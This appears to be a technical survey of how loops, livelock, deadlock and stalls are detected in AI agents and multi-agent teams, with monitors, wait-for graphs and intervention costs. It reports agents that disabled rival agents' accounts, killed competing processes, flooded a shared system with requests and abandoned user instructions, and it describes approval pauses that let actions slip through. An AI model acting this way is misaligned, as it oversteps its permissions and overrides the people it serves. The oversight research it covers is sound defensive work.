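Repetition is a weak sign of failure because successful agents repeat themselves too. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* includes a checklist in which step repetition is a fault only if the agent redoes a completed step "without new context". By that definition, rerunning the tests after an edit is fine, but a rule that compares only the commands would treat it the same as rerunning them when nothing has changed.

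*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that carry out investigations, found repetition in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash. If half of all runs succeeded, 55% of the runs flagged by an alarm based on repetition alone would be successful. The study suggests that some repetition is a natural part of exploring a problem.

Developers have reason to look for repeated steps. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 logs from seven multi-agent systems into 14 types, a classification called MAST. Step repetition was the most common type at 15.7%, and failure to recognise that the task was complete accounted for 12.4%. The 14 percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all the failures found, and the 15.7% doesn't mean that about one run in six involved repetition.

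The classification is reasonably reliable. Three experts reached close agreement on how to apply it, and OpenAI's o1 model then labelled most of the logs. Cemri and colleagues checked o1's labels against the experts' and found that it caught 77% of the failures they had marked, and that 83% of its labels were correct. The frequencies are less useful today because the systems ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models from 2025 or earlier. The frequencies also varied between systems, and the logs include loops between several agents as well as loops within one.

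An agent can complete its task correctly and still fall into livelock if it doesn't recognize that it has finished. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes an agent asked to calculate a company's average profit from a file. It found the correct answer early, then kept rereading the file and repeating the calculation until it reached its turn limit. A stall rule would eventually detect this, because an agent can't improve on its best result once the task is finished. A harness that can check the result could end the run much sooner.

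Yu and colleagues ran seven models from the era of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 on four tasks each. They counted three identical tool calls in a row as livelock and found it in nine of the 28 runs. They report rates as high as 100%, but each rate is based on one or two runs. One of the nine livelocks occurred when Llama 3.1 attempted a profit calculation. The other eight occurred when the request was malicious or posed an ethical dilemma, but with so few runs this could be chance. The results show that livelock can happen without a bug in the tools, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens in current agents.

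### Monitors that look for repeated reasoning

Text-matching rules can't detect an agent that repeats the same argument in different words. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) tested two monitors designed for this problem, mainly on Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model.

One monitor has the agent's own model check its progress. After every two steps, the model receives a separate request to review the three most recent steps and judge whether the agent is on track, looping, drifting away from the task or stuck. If it finds a problem, it writes short guidance, which the harness adds to the agent's instructions. These checks took about 11% of the running time.

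The other monitor, called a probe, uses hidden states, the numbers a model calculates internally while it writes. The probe averages the hidden states from one of the model's 42 layers over the last ten tokens (words or parts of words). A simple statistical formula then converts the average into a probability that the agent is in trouble. If the probability is above 0.55, the harness adds guidance. Khan and Khan measured no extra running time, because the model calculates the hidden states anyway.

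They trained the probe on only 35 steps, of which the self-judging monitor had labelled 25 as on track and 10 as in trouble. On steps held back from training, the probe's AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen troubled step above a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.840. Guessing would score 0.5. That result is from the best of four layers, and the other three scored between 0.72 and 0.78. Choosing the best of four on so few examples tends to inflate the score. The probe also learned to predict the monitor's labels, which may not match whether the agent was making progress.

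In two early sessions on the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), the self-judging monitor reduced the overlap in wording between consecutive steps by 52% to 62%. In a larger experiment, it made almost no difference to repetition or quality on average. That experiment used six tasks, including the liar paradox and choosing a database, with three runs of six steps for each combination of task and monitor.

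The probe did better in the larger experiment, raising quality by an average of 0.471 standard deviations. But most of that gain came from the liar paradox task, and the average for the other five tasks was only 0.16. Some of the evaluation tasks were also in the probe's training data.

Khan and Khan suggest using monitors for loop-prone tasks and leaving them off for structured tasks such as designing an algorithm. Their results for individual tasks don't support this advice. The self-judging monitor's effects on the two loop-prone tasks were +0.71 and −0.82, which average −0.06, but they report +0.37 in their summary. The probe's effects on the two structured tasks were 0.00 and +0.73, which average +0.37, but they report zero.

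Chance and biased grading could explain much of what remains, because the model graded its own work and quality sometimes improved in runs where the monitor never intervened. Khan and Khan describe their work as a feasibility study. It shows that a harness can run such a monitor with little overhead, but not yet that the monitor recognises a lack of progress.

None of the tasks involved tools, so there were no files or test results to check. A reasoning monitor would probably be most useful in similar situations, such as the long investigation during which the number of failing tests doesn't change. The probe also needs access to the model's hidden states, which operators usually have only when they run the model on their own machines.

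### Finding unbounded loops before an agent runs

Some loops are visible in the code around the model before anyone starts the agent. Hou and colleagues found the unlimited retries in NVIDIA's assistant with a program called IAL-Scan, which works as follows:

1. It translates a project's code into a common format that records model calls, tool calls, loops, stored data and limits. Some loops exist only in a framework's settings, for example when a tool's result automatically goes back to the model, so IAL-Scan includes rules for eight agent frameworks.
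2. It connects these records in a graph and searches for closed paths.
3. It keeps a path if the agent can reach it and each round does something costly, such as calling a model, or adds to the stored data.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole path. An exit that depends on the model's reply doesn't count, and neither does a limit that covers only an inner loop.
5. A language model reviews the remaining cases and removes those that the code shows to be harmless.

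The search of 6,549 repositories produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. The language model reduced the candidates to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of those (92%). The other six loops had limits that IAL-Scan failed to recognise. One relied on a framework's default limit of three rounds.

Hou and colleagues did not measure IAL-Scan's recall, the share of all unbounded loops that it finds, across the full set of repositories. They ran two other methods on the 264 projects, one using a coding agent and the other giving files directly to a language model. They then checked 239 places that only those methods had flagged and confirmed seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. Its recall on those projects was therefore at most 68 out of 75, or 91%, and lower if all three methods missed others. The comparison did not cover the other 6,285 repositories, where IAL-Scan had found no candidates.

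The language model's review also varies between runs. Three runs on the same projects produced the same 340 candidates, but the review kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops. A developer who wants to miss as few loops as possible could skip the review, but would then have to check 272 harmless candidates by hand.

Like SPIN, IAL-Scan searches a graph for cycles, but it has no progress labels and looks for missing limits instead. Hou and colleagues exclude cases where the lack of progress depends on the meaning of the agent's actions and can't be inferred from the code. IAL-Scan would therefore report nothing about a coding agent with a step limit, even if the agent spent nearly all its steps alternating between nine and ten failing tests.

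## Circular waits and stalling in teams of agents

Suppose the software company puts three agents on its next release. The release agent needs the release notes to decide whether the new version is major or minor. The documentation agent can't finish the notes without the final names of some new functions. The coding agent chooses those names, but company policy lets it rename functions only in a major version, so it waits for the release agent's decision.

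None of the agents can proceed, but an overseer who examined these waits one at a time would find nothing wrong, because each looks like a genuine dependency.

### The four conditions for deadlock

Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, list four conditions that must all hold for tasks to deadlock over resources:

- **Mutual exclusion.** Each task needs exclusive control of its resources.
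- **Wait for.** A task keeps what it has while it waits for more.
- **No preemption.** Nobody can take a resource away before the task has finished with it.
- **Circular wait.** The tasks form a closed chain, and each one holds something that the next one has requested.

Their illustration is traffic moving around a square, with a car blocking each corner. Two cars can't share a space, each car keeps its space until the next space is free, nobody can lift the cars out, and the blocked cars form a circle.

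A designer can prevent deadlock by ruling out one of its necessary conditions. Coffman and colleagues describe three ways to do this. A task can request everything it needs at once, give up what it holds when it is refused more, or request resources in a fixed order. Requesting everything at once is hard for agents, which discover many of their needs only after they start work. A fixed order is easier for a harness to enforce. If every agent must reserve the test server before the demonstration site, no agent can hold the site while waiting for the server.

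These rules don't help the three agents on the release, because the agents are waiting for information rather than for exclusive use of something. Like the blocked cars, though, they are in a circular wait. A wait-for graph, a diagram with an arrow from each waiting party to the party it waits for, shows the cycle: release → documentation → coding → release.

A circle in the graph doesn't always mean deadlock. If the company has two identical test servers, an agent in the circle may be waiting for either of them, and an agent outside the circle may soon release one.

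### Following the arrows from agent to agent

When one harness runs all the agents, it can store the whole graph and search it for circles. Agents that belong to different teams or companies may have no central program. *Distributed Deadlock Detection* (Chandy, Misra and Haas, 1983) gives an algorithm for this case, of a type now called edge-chasing. It assumes that every message eventually arrives and that messages from one process to another arrive in the order sent.

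The algorithm uses short messages called probes. A probe (i, j, k) belongs to a search on behalf of process i, and travels from process j to process k. For the three agents, the search works like this:

1. The release agent has been waiting for ten minutes. Its harness sends the probe (release, release, documentation).
2. The documentation agent is also waiting and hasn't delivered the notes. Its harness records that the release agent depends on it, then sends (release, documentation, coding).
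3. The coding agent is waiting too, so its harness makes the same kind of record and sends (release, coding, release).
4. The release agent's harness receives a probe from its own search, which means that the release agent is waiting for itself.

If the coding agent had been working, its harness would have discarded the probe and the search would have ended. A harness also discards any probe whose dependency it has already recorded, so probes can't circulate forever. It erases these records when its agent resumes work.

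Chandy and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds every deadlock and reports no false ones. A search uses at most one probe for each pair of processes that communicate. A process can avoid needless searches by waiting until it has been idle for some time before starting one. The harnesses should handle the probes, since a model computes nothing while it waits.

But the algorithm can't detect a wait for an agent that is busy achieving nothing. Suppose the coding agent is endlessly reformatting its files instead of waiting for a decision. Its harness discards every probe, and the release agent waits forever without triggering an alarm. Chandy and colleagues accept this limit because determining whether a looping process will ever finish amounts to the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. An overseer therefore needs a stall rule for busy agents as well as a search for circular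 waits among the waiting ones.

### Waiting for all or for any one

The probe algorithm assumes that an agent needs everything it has requested, but sometimes one answer is enough. Suppose the coding agent could get the version decision from either the release agent or the product manager. The three agents would still be waiting in a circle, but if the manager is at work, a reply from the manager would free them all.

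When any one reply is enough for a waiting agent to continue, a deadlock requires what Chandy and colleagues call a knot. An agent is in a knot if every agent it can reach by following the arrows can also reach it. Their second algorithm detects this with queries and replies. A waiting agent sends a query to every agent it is waiting for, and each recipient that is also waiting passes the query on in the same way. The recipient replies only after it has received replies to all its own queries. If it has already handled a query from the same search, it replies at once. A working agent doesn't reply.

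In the example, the release agent's query reaches the documentation agent, then the coding agent, then the release agent again and the manager. The manager is busy and doesn't reply, so the coding agent can't reply either, and the release agent never declares a deadlock. If the manager were instead waiting for the release notes, every query would get a reply and the release agent would correctly declare one. (A person won't answer queries from a harness, so a program would have to keep track of what the manager is waiting for.)

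A wait record that lists several expected respondents should state whether the agent needs replies from all of them or only one. If one of two respondents is stuck and the other is free, a harness that wrongly assumed the agent needed both replies would raise a false alarm. A harness that wrongly assumed one reply was enough would miss a deadlock.

### Waits that exist only in prose

Both algorithms need a record of who is waiting for whom. Chandy and colleagues warn that detection may fail if a process has an incorrect list of the processes it is waiting for. Agents often have no such list. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) find many parallels between teams of agents and networks of computers. But they note that agents communicate in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous, and that their failures can lie in what a message means.

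A 2026 post on the blog tianpan.co describes a seven-step plan in which step 4 waits for step 5, and step 5 waits for step 7. As worded, step 7 also needs the result of step 4, but the plan's list of dependencies leaves this out, so the program that runs the plan doesn't detect the circular wait. Meanwhile, the agent looks busy because it keeps writing about why step 4 is taking so long.

The post recommends checking the plan before running it. A program builds a graph from the declared dependencies and any mention of another step's output, searches it for cycles, and returns a faulty plan to the model with the cycle quoted. This takes little compute, but it finds only dependencies that the program or a helper model can recognise in the text, and the post reports no measurements of how many it misses.

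The post also argues, too pessimistically, that standard deadlock detection doesn't work here because no agent holds a lock. Chandy and colleagues designed their second algorithm for processes that wait for messages, without any locks. It fails on the seven-step plan only because one arrow is missing.

Wait records can supply the missing arrows, because each open record names the waiting agent and the agent expected to respond. In AutoSwarm, a similar check takes place before a request is sent, to confirm that the recipient can answer without the sender's work. Records can go out of date, though. If the documentation agent has received the function names but its record is still open, the graph contains an arrow that no longer applies. The harness should therefore check each wait in the circle against the state of the work before raising an alarm.

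### Agents that defer to each other

Two agents can also create a circular wait by politely deferring to each other. Suppose the release notes need an opening summary. The documentation agent writes, "You know this release best, so I'll leave the summary to you." The release agent replies, "It's your document, so I'll wait for your draft." Both end their turns, although either could write the summary in a minute without anything from the other.

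If both agents record their waits, the graph shows a circle of two. Each wait comes from the agent's own message, so both are self-imposed. But the documentation agent may record nothing, because it believes it has handed over the summary and isn't waiting. To catch this, the harness can require every unfinished task to have an owner that has accepted it. The harness could then detect that the summary has no owner without interpreting the conversation.

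Little direct evidence exists on how often agents stall this way. The nearest findings concern agents that give way in discussion. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams of language models fell short by 6.3% to 41.1% even when they knew which member was the expert. The teams tended to compromise instead of relying on the expert, and larger teams did this more.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a related test in which four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were spread among them. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups built on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, and groups built on the other models in 17% to 36%. These tests measured agreement, not waiting, so they make mutual deference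 plausible but don't show how common it is.

### A livelock between a critic and a fixer

Suppose a fixer agent repairs code whenever a test fails, and a critic agent reviews the code for reliability and may edit it. An upload script retries up to three times if the network fails. These retries make one test exceed its time limit, so the fixer removes them. The critic then finds that the script no longer handles network failures and restores the retries.

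| Time | Agent | Change to the upload script | Hash of the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | | Original version, with retries | 4e1 |
| 10:06 | Fixer | Removes the retries so the test finishes in time | b72 |
| 10:13 | Critic | Restores the retries so uploads survive a fault | 4e1 |
| 10:19 | Fixer | Removes the retries | b72 |
| 10:27 | Critic | Restores the retries | 4e1 |

Checks on each agent alone can miss this livelock. The fixer repairs each failing test within a few steps, so a stall rule that restarts with each task records only successes. The critic finds a real defect in each review and corrects it. Both agents do other work in between and word their explanations differently each time, so rules that detect repeated actions may not trigger. The wait-for graph has no arrows, because neither agent is waiting.

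The harness can detect the loop by storing a hash of the shared script and the name of the agent that edited it after every change. By 10:27, the script has been in the same state three times, and two agents have taken turns changing it.

The harness should hash each file separately, because the whole project never returns to an earlier state if twenty other agents are adding code. The critic might still restore the retries with a different comment, which changes the hash, so it would help to remove comments and standardise the layout before hashing. If the critic rewrites the code in a new way each time, the harness could compare test results instead, because the slow test will still alternate between passing and failing.

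### Why random delays cure collisions but not disagreements

Two people who block each other in a corridor usually get past because one of them happens to pause. Jitter, the random delay that Amazon's engineers add to retries, works the same way. If two agents collide when writing to a file, and each retries at one of ten moments chosen at random, the chance of another collision is one in ten, and the chance of three more in a row is one in a thousand. This works because either agent can go first.

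The harness should choose the delay, since agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". If such agents tried to pick random delays themselves, they might well pick the same ones.

Random delays spread requests out but don't reduce their number, so the system also needs to limit how often each agent can ask. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

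By contrast, a delay of any length only slows the loop between the critic and the fixer, because the fixer still needs a fast test and the critic still needs a script that survives network faults. Somebody has to settle the conflict, for example by giving the test a longer time limit or by having it simulate the network.

Anthropic studied a more serious disagreement, in which three agents built on the same model each had to rewrite a program on a shared machine in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. In runs of up to four hours, with every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing processes.

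Across 120 runs per model, some conflicts ended by force, when one agent locked the others out, some in passivity, when all but one gave up, and some in a truce. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents that reached a truce often asked a person to intervene, which is appropriate because only the users could say which language they wanted.

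In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The Go and TypeScript agents lost to the Rust agent and withdrew. That ended the conflict, but two agents had abandoned their users' instructions under a rule that no user had approved. A detector that checked only whether the activity had ended would have counted this as a success.

### What happened when agents shared locks

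*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) describes how the software company Cursor tried to have many agents work on one project. At first, the agents had equal rank. Each read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, and a lock stopped two agents from claiming the same task.

Twenty agents that used a lock to coordinate changes to a shared file slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Some held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Others failed while holding it, tried to acquire it when they already had it, or changed the file without it. Leases, which expire automatically, would have freed the lock when an agent forgot to release it, but Lin reports that the lock was a bottleneck even when it worked correctly.

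Amdahl's law, which Mieczkowski and colleagues apply to teams of agents, gives a sense of how severe the bottleneck was. If a share p of the work can proceed in parallel and n agents do it, the team is faster than one agent by at most

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

With n = 20, a speedup of two to three corresponds to a team in which about 30% to 47% of the work must be done by one agent at a time. Lin gives no timings, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why adding agents wouldn't have helped much. Even a thousand agents could at best have been two to three and a half times as fast as one. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested teams of up to five agents and found that they sped up most on independent tasks, usually by less than the law's maximum, and gained almost nothing when most tasks depended on earlier ones.

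Cursor first replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control, so no agent had to wait for one. Any agent could read the file at any time, but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. A slow agent could still starve if faster ones kept changing the file first. Lin calls the new scheme simpler and more robust, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project. They worked for long periods without making progress.

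The company then gave the agents different roles. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Workers each complete one task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts afresh. With this arrangement, hundreds of workers wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Cursor had also tried an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but removed it because it caused more bottlenecks than it solved.

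This is a company's account of its own product, without a controlled comparison, and the models date from around the start of 2026. Still, it shows that removing a wait can expose a livelock. Once the agents stopped queuing for the lock, they were all active, so an overseer who watched only for waiting would have thought the problem was solved.

### How larger teams stall

Anthropic measured something similar when it asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. As teams grew, they merged a smaller share of their pull requests, which are proposals to add an agent's code changes to the shared version. The drop was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In teams of 80, these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Counting only the pull requests opened would have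 made progress look rapid.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with real file sharing. Assigning roles or making one agent chief executive made little difference, and all the games were poor.

Each team in these experiments had one goal, whereas in *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different user but share a limited resource. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a token budget for overnight jobs, programmers sharing a queue for merging code, patients booking at a full clinic, and people placing a group order or booking. They compared a team of agents that could message one another, a silent team, and a single coordinator that served every user. They usually ran each scenario 20 times with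 each arrangement.

In the shared-budget setting with Claude Opus 5, teams that could communicate achieved 30% of the best achievable value, compared with 64% for the coordinators and 7% for the silent teams. With Sonnet 5, the corresponding figures were 12%, 32% and 2%. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever tried to act fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

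The absolute change was smaller than those percentages suggest. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the average number of active agents rose from 3.3 to 4. With Sonnet 5, it fell from 2.6 to 1.6. So a few agents acted whatever the size of the team, and nearly all the added agents did nothing. Inaction wasn't always wrong, because the budget couldn't cover every job. But larger teams also scored lower, and Paliskara and colleagues found that lower scores were associated with less participation, later starts and, above all, tokens spent on jobs that never finished. The large and small teams worked on different scenarios, so team size may not explain all of the difference.

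Some large teams stopped early. In 96% of the 16-agent runs with GPT-5.6 Terra, no agent tried to act in the last third of the night. A stall detector that monitors a single agent would have trouble distinguishing a stalled agent from one that has finished its jobs, because both do nothing. The harness would have to check whether useful work and budget both remained.

In the clinic, the harness made a stall permanent by retiring any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. This happened in 118 of the 120 silent-team runs with GPT-5.6 Terra. In half of those runs, each patient's information arrived over several calls, and 75 of these calls went unanswered because they went to agents that the harness had already retired. At least 63 urgent patients were affected, and none of them got an appointment in time. Retiring a silent agent is safe only if somebody else handles the messages later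 sent to it.

### Fixes that worked in some settings

Paliskara and colleagues tried several remedies, mostly with the two Claude models:

| Setting | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | Add a lead that ranks jobs by value | Better than a team without a lead at every size, but no better than the coordinator with 16 users |
| Merge queue, one test machine | Add a lead without guidance | Worse: Opus 5 fell from 65% to 38% of the best result, Sonnet 5 from 55% to 44% |
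| Merge queue, one test machine | Give the agents a written charter and no lead | Opus 5 rose to 81%, Sonnet 5 only to 58% |
| Merge queue, one test machine | Tell the agents the order of priority | Opus 5 rose to 97%, Sonnet 5 to 67% |
| Merge queue, one test machine | Also tell the last in the order to stand down | Sonnet 5 rose to 95%, but Opus 5 reached only 83% |
| Clinic | Tell agents to book urgent patients the same day, before ending the call, and to act on what relatives report | Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, Sonnet 5 from 65.3% to 91.8% |
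| Group order | Let only a lead place the order | No better than simply running the failed cases again |
| Group order | Block the order while the agent has unread messages | Recovered 73% of failed cases with Opus 5 and 62% with Sonnet 5, against 46% and 30% when simply run again |

The last remedy worked because the agents needed to wait longer before ordering. One user in each group had made a particular request, and in 94% to 99% of completed runs it had been sent to the agent that placed the order. But it had entered that agent's conversation before the order in only 47% to 67% of them. The agent can end the block itself by reading its messages, although a steady stream of new ones could keep postponing the order.

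The comparisons between leads and coordinators are not quite fair, because the leads' instructions were to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone". The tests of the priority order had only four or five runs per scenario, so the differences between 83% and 97% could partly be due to chance.

One instruction given to the leads resembles a wait record with a deadline. A lead that held part of the budget in reserve had to name the risk it was guarding against and set a time for releasing the money to other jobs. In the shared-budget setting, once the lead was ranking jobs by value, adding this rule and another about deferring to the lead changed the average score by less than 0.01. The rule may prevent forgotten reserves, but there is no sign in the experiment that these were a large part of the problem.

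### How a thousand agents shared out a proof

Large teams can do well when their agents seldom have to wait for one another. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the work of dozens of agents and a researcher. The agents' early attempts had failed because they lost track of the state of the project. A platform called Prove2Me solved this with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. An agent could use the graph to find unproved statements that were ready to work on, instead of claiming one that couldn't proceed until another was finished.

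*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a second attempt without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. The 1,000 agents were given 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 results from the earlier proof. One lead agent was to split the problem and assign the parts to 999 helpers, who were to ask the lead if a task was unclear.

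The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database, which could handle writes from all 1,000 at once. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and submitted its proofs to a shared version, where a grader checked them. The team finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first attempt.

Both Cursor's first system and the Fermat team's let agents claim tasks from a shared list. The results probably differed partly because a database holds a lock only for the moment it takes to record a claim, whereas Cursor's agents kept the file locked until they remembered to release it. The Fermat team also had a lead, newer models and a task that divides well, so the difference can't be attributed to the database alone.

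Martin and colleagues do not mention the harness expiring claims or checking for idle or blocked helpers. It did send the lead 19 reminders of the remaining time, about one every hour and a half, each encouraging it to continue. If a helper had claimed a statement and then stalled, its claim would have stayed in the database until another agent noticed. The best place to look would have been the grader's results, which showed which of the 60 statements still had no accepted proof, whatever the agents had written in their notes.

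## Acting on an alarm and testing the detector

An alarm means only that a wait or a stretch of activity looks needless. The overseer, or a harness acting for the overseer, still has to choose a response, and some responses can do more damage than the wait. For example, restarting the release agent could make it publish the same version twice.

### Responses in order of disturbance

The overseer should usually start with the response that disturbs the work least and go further only if it fails:

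| Response | What the overseer does | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the awaited event | Reads the test server's status or the approval form | Usually nothing, though some checks leave traces |
| 2. Ask the agent to justify the wait | Asks for the event and the source of the requirement | A genuine wait, if the agent takes the question as a hint to stop waiting |
| 3. Show the agent evidence | Points to the event that has happened, or reports that a full search found no such requirement | A genuine wait, if the search missed the rule |
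| 4. Release unblocked work | Tells the agent to continue with tasks that don't depend on the wait | Tasks that did depend on it |
| 5. Reassign the task | Gives the task to another agent | Work that both agents do, and knowledge the first agent never wrote down |
| 6. Restart with a fresh context | Ends the run and starts a new one from stored records | Unsaved work, and anything that shouldn't happen twice |
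| 7. Call a person | Asks somebody to decide | The person's time, and their attention to later alarms |

Even reading can have side effects. In one task by Maldaner and colleagues, the user wants to know when unread messages appear but tells the agent not to open the chats, because the senders would see that someone had read their messages.

The question in the second response should be neutral, such as "What event would end this wait, and where does the requirement come from?" An agent asked "Why are you still waiting?" might abandon a wait it should keep.

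Evidence that the agent can check, such as an entry on the release form, works best, but the agent may still not act on it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. Even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions. The overseer should therefore watch the agent's next few actions instead of relying on a reply such as "Understood".

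Releasing other work is riskier than it looks, because a pause may not cover all the related actions. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six agent frameworks, five of which can hold an action until a person approves it. In all five, the pause stopped only the branch of work containing that action. If a release agent requested publication and an announcement email in the same step, the email could go out while the manager was still considering the publication. An action went ahead this way in 215 of 1,200 runs with real models. The fault didn't appear in ordinary customer-service tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time. An overseer who releases work should compare the tasks with the blocked work in the wait record and then name the ones to release, instead of telling the agent to carry on with everything else.

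After a task is reassigned, both the old and new agents may act as its owner. Fencing tokens can be used to reject late writes from the first agent, but the second may still read the same invented requirement in the same notes and start waiting too.

A restart can repeat actions in two ways. In one framework design that Khan tested, resuming after an approval pause ran earlier actions a second time. In several frameworks, an action could also take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out, so the old run might publish after the new one had started. Before a restart, the harness should confirm that the old run's tools have stopped. It should then find logged actions that have no recorded outcome and check at each destination whether the action took effect. This check works only if the harness logs each action before running it, as Joshi's rule requires.

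Khan's remedy is a separate program, SoundGate, that every action with outside effects must pass through. It holds an action until somebody decides, cancels it if the answer is no, runs it only once after a restart, and blocks actions from cancelled runs. In Khan's tests it prevented all of these faults and added about a millisecond to each change. It gives no protection if a tool can affect the outside world without going through it.

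Calling a person comes last because people have limited attention, but the overseer should skip straight to it if the next response could cause irreversible harm.

### Experiments with corrections and warnings

No published experiment seems to compare these seven responses on needless waits. The nearest ones interrupt agents that have gone wrong in other ways.

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for coding agents at Meta. At regular intervals, a model reads the agent's log and looks for loops, repeated tool failures and departures from the user's instructions. If it finds a problem, the harness adds a short correction to the conversation. Agents recovered in 90.93% of conversations with one correction and 79.07% of those with several.

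These rates probably overstate the benefit. A conversation gets a second correction mainly when the agent is still in trouble, so the first group contains the easier cases. Some agents would also have recovered without help, and Nanda and colleagues noticed that this sometimes made late corrections redundant. Their 15-day trial is a better test because only half of the traffic had the system. With it, engineers stepped in 4.2% less often per session and token use fell by 5.3%. Among the failed corrections that the researchers examined, the agent ignored the advice in 37% and ended the task too early in 22%.

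Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how often agents recover from errors without help. In logs of agents using websites and desktop programs, the agents resolved 725 of the 1,403 errors found (52%). The median recovery took two steps in one group of tasks and three in the other, although the slowest took 78. This supports giving a busy agent a grace period of a few steps before interrupting it. A grace period counted in steps would never end for a sleeping agent, because it takes no steps.

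Interruptions can also make agents worse. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict from an agent's steps whether it would fail. The predictions were accurate, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the model predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, the success rates were as follows:

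| Agent's model | No interruption | Undo the last action | Add a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 36.7% |

Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. In a separate comparison, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 51% of the time when interruptions were based on the predictions and 49% when it was interrupted equally often without them, so most of the damage came from interrupting at all rather than from poor timing. More detailed feedback helped Qwen-3-8B a little but lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate to 24.7%.

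The agents in this experiment had at most 15 actions and nothing to wait for, so the size of the effect may not carry over to long-running agents. The experiment does show that an accurate detector can still do harm if the agent responds badly to correction. Khan and Khan, by contrast, found that guidance made no measurable difference to the quality of two very small models' work.

### When an interruption is worth its cost

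Let p be the probability that a wait is needless, Ci the cost of wrongly interrupting a genuine wait, and Cw the cost of leaving a needless wait alone. Interrupting costs (1 − p)Ci on average, and leaving the agent alone costs pCw. Interrupting is therefore cheaper when

p > Ci / (Ci + Cw)

If a wrong interruption costs $20 and a needless wait costs $5, p must exceed 20/25, or 0.8.

The order of responses matters because each has its own Ci. If reading the approval form costs one cent, it is worth doing whenever p exceeds 0.002, which is true after almost any alarm. If a restart could waste $95 of work, restarting is worthwhile only if p exceeds 0.95.

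The rule assumes that a justified interruption always ends the needless wait. If such interruptions work only a fraction r of the time, Cw in the formula becomes rCw. With r = 0.5, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.8 to 0.89.

Vasudev and colleagues derive the same kind of rule from success rates. If interruptions rescue a share r of the runs that would have failed and ruin a share d of those that would have succeeded, they help when the failure rate exceeds d/(r + d). In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. Without interruptions, the agent failed about 89% of the time, so interruptions were expected to help slightly. In the full test, the success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with added warnings.

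Someone has to estimate how much harm a missed problem and a needless interruption would each do, and people may disagree. Khan and Khan rank the missed problem as worse, which would put the threshold below one half. That threshold may suit an agent thinking through an open question, but it would be a poor choice for one waiting for a 40-minute test run.

### How rarity affects alarms

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if needless waits are rare. Nobody seems to have measured how common self-imposed waits are, but Nanda and colleagues found loops in 5.21% of the coding sessions they sampled.

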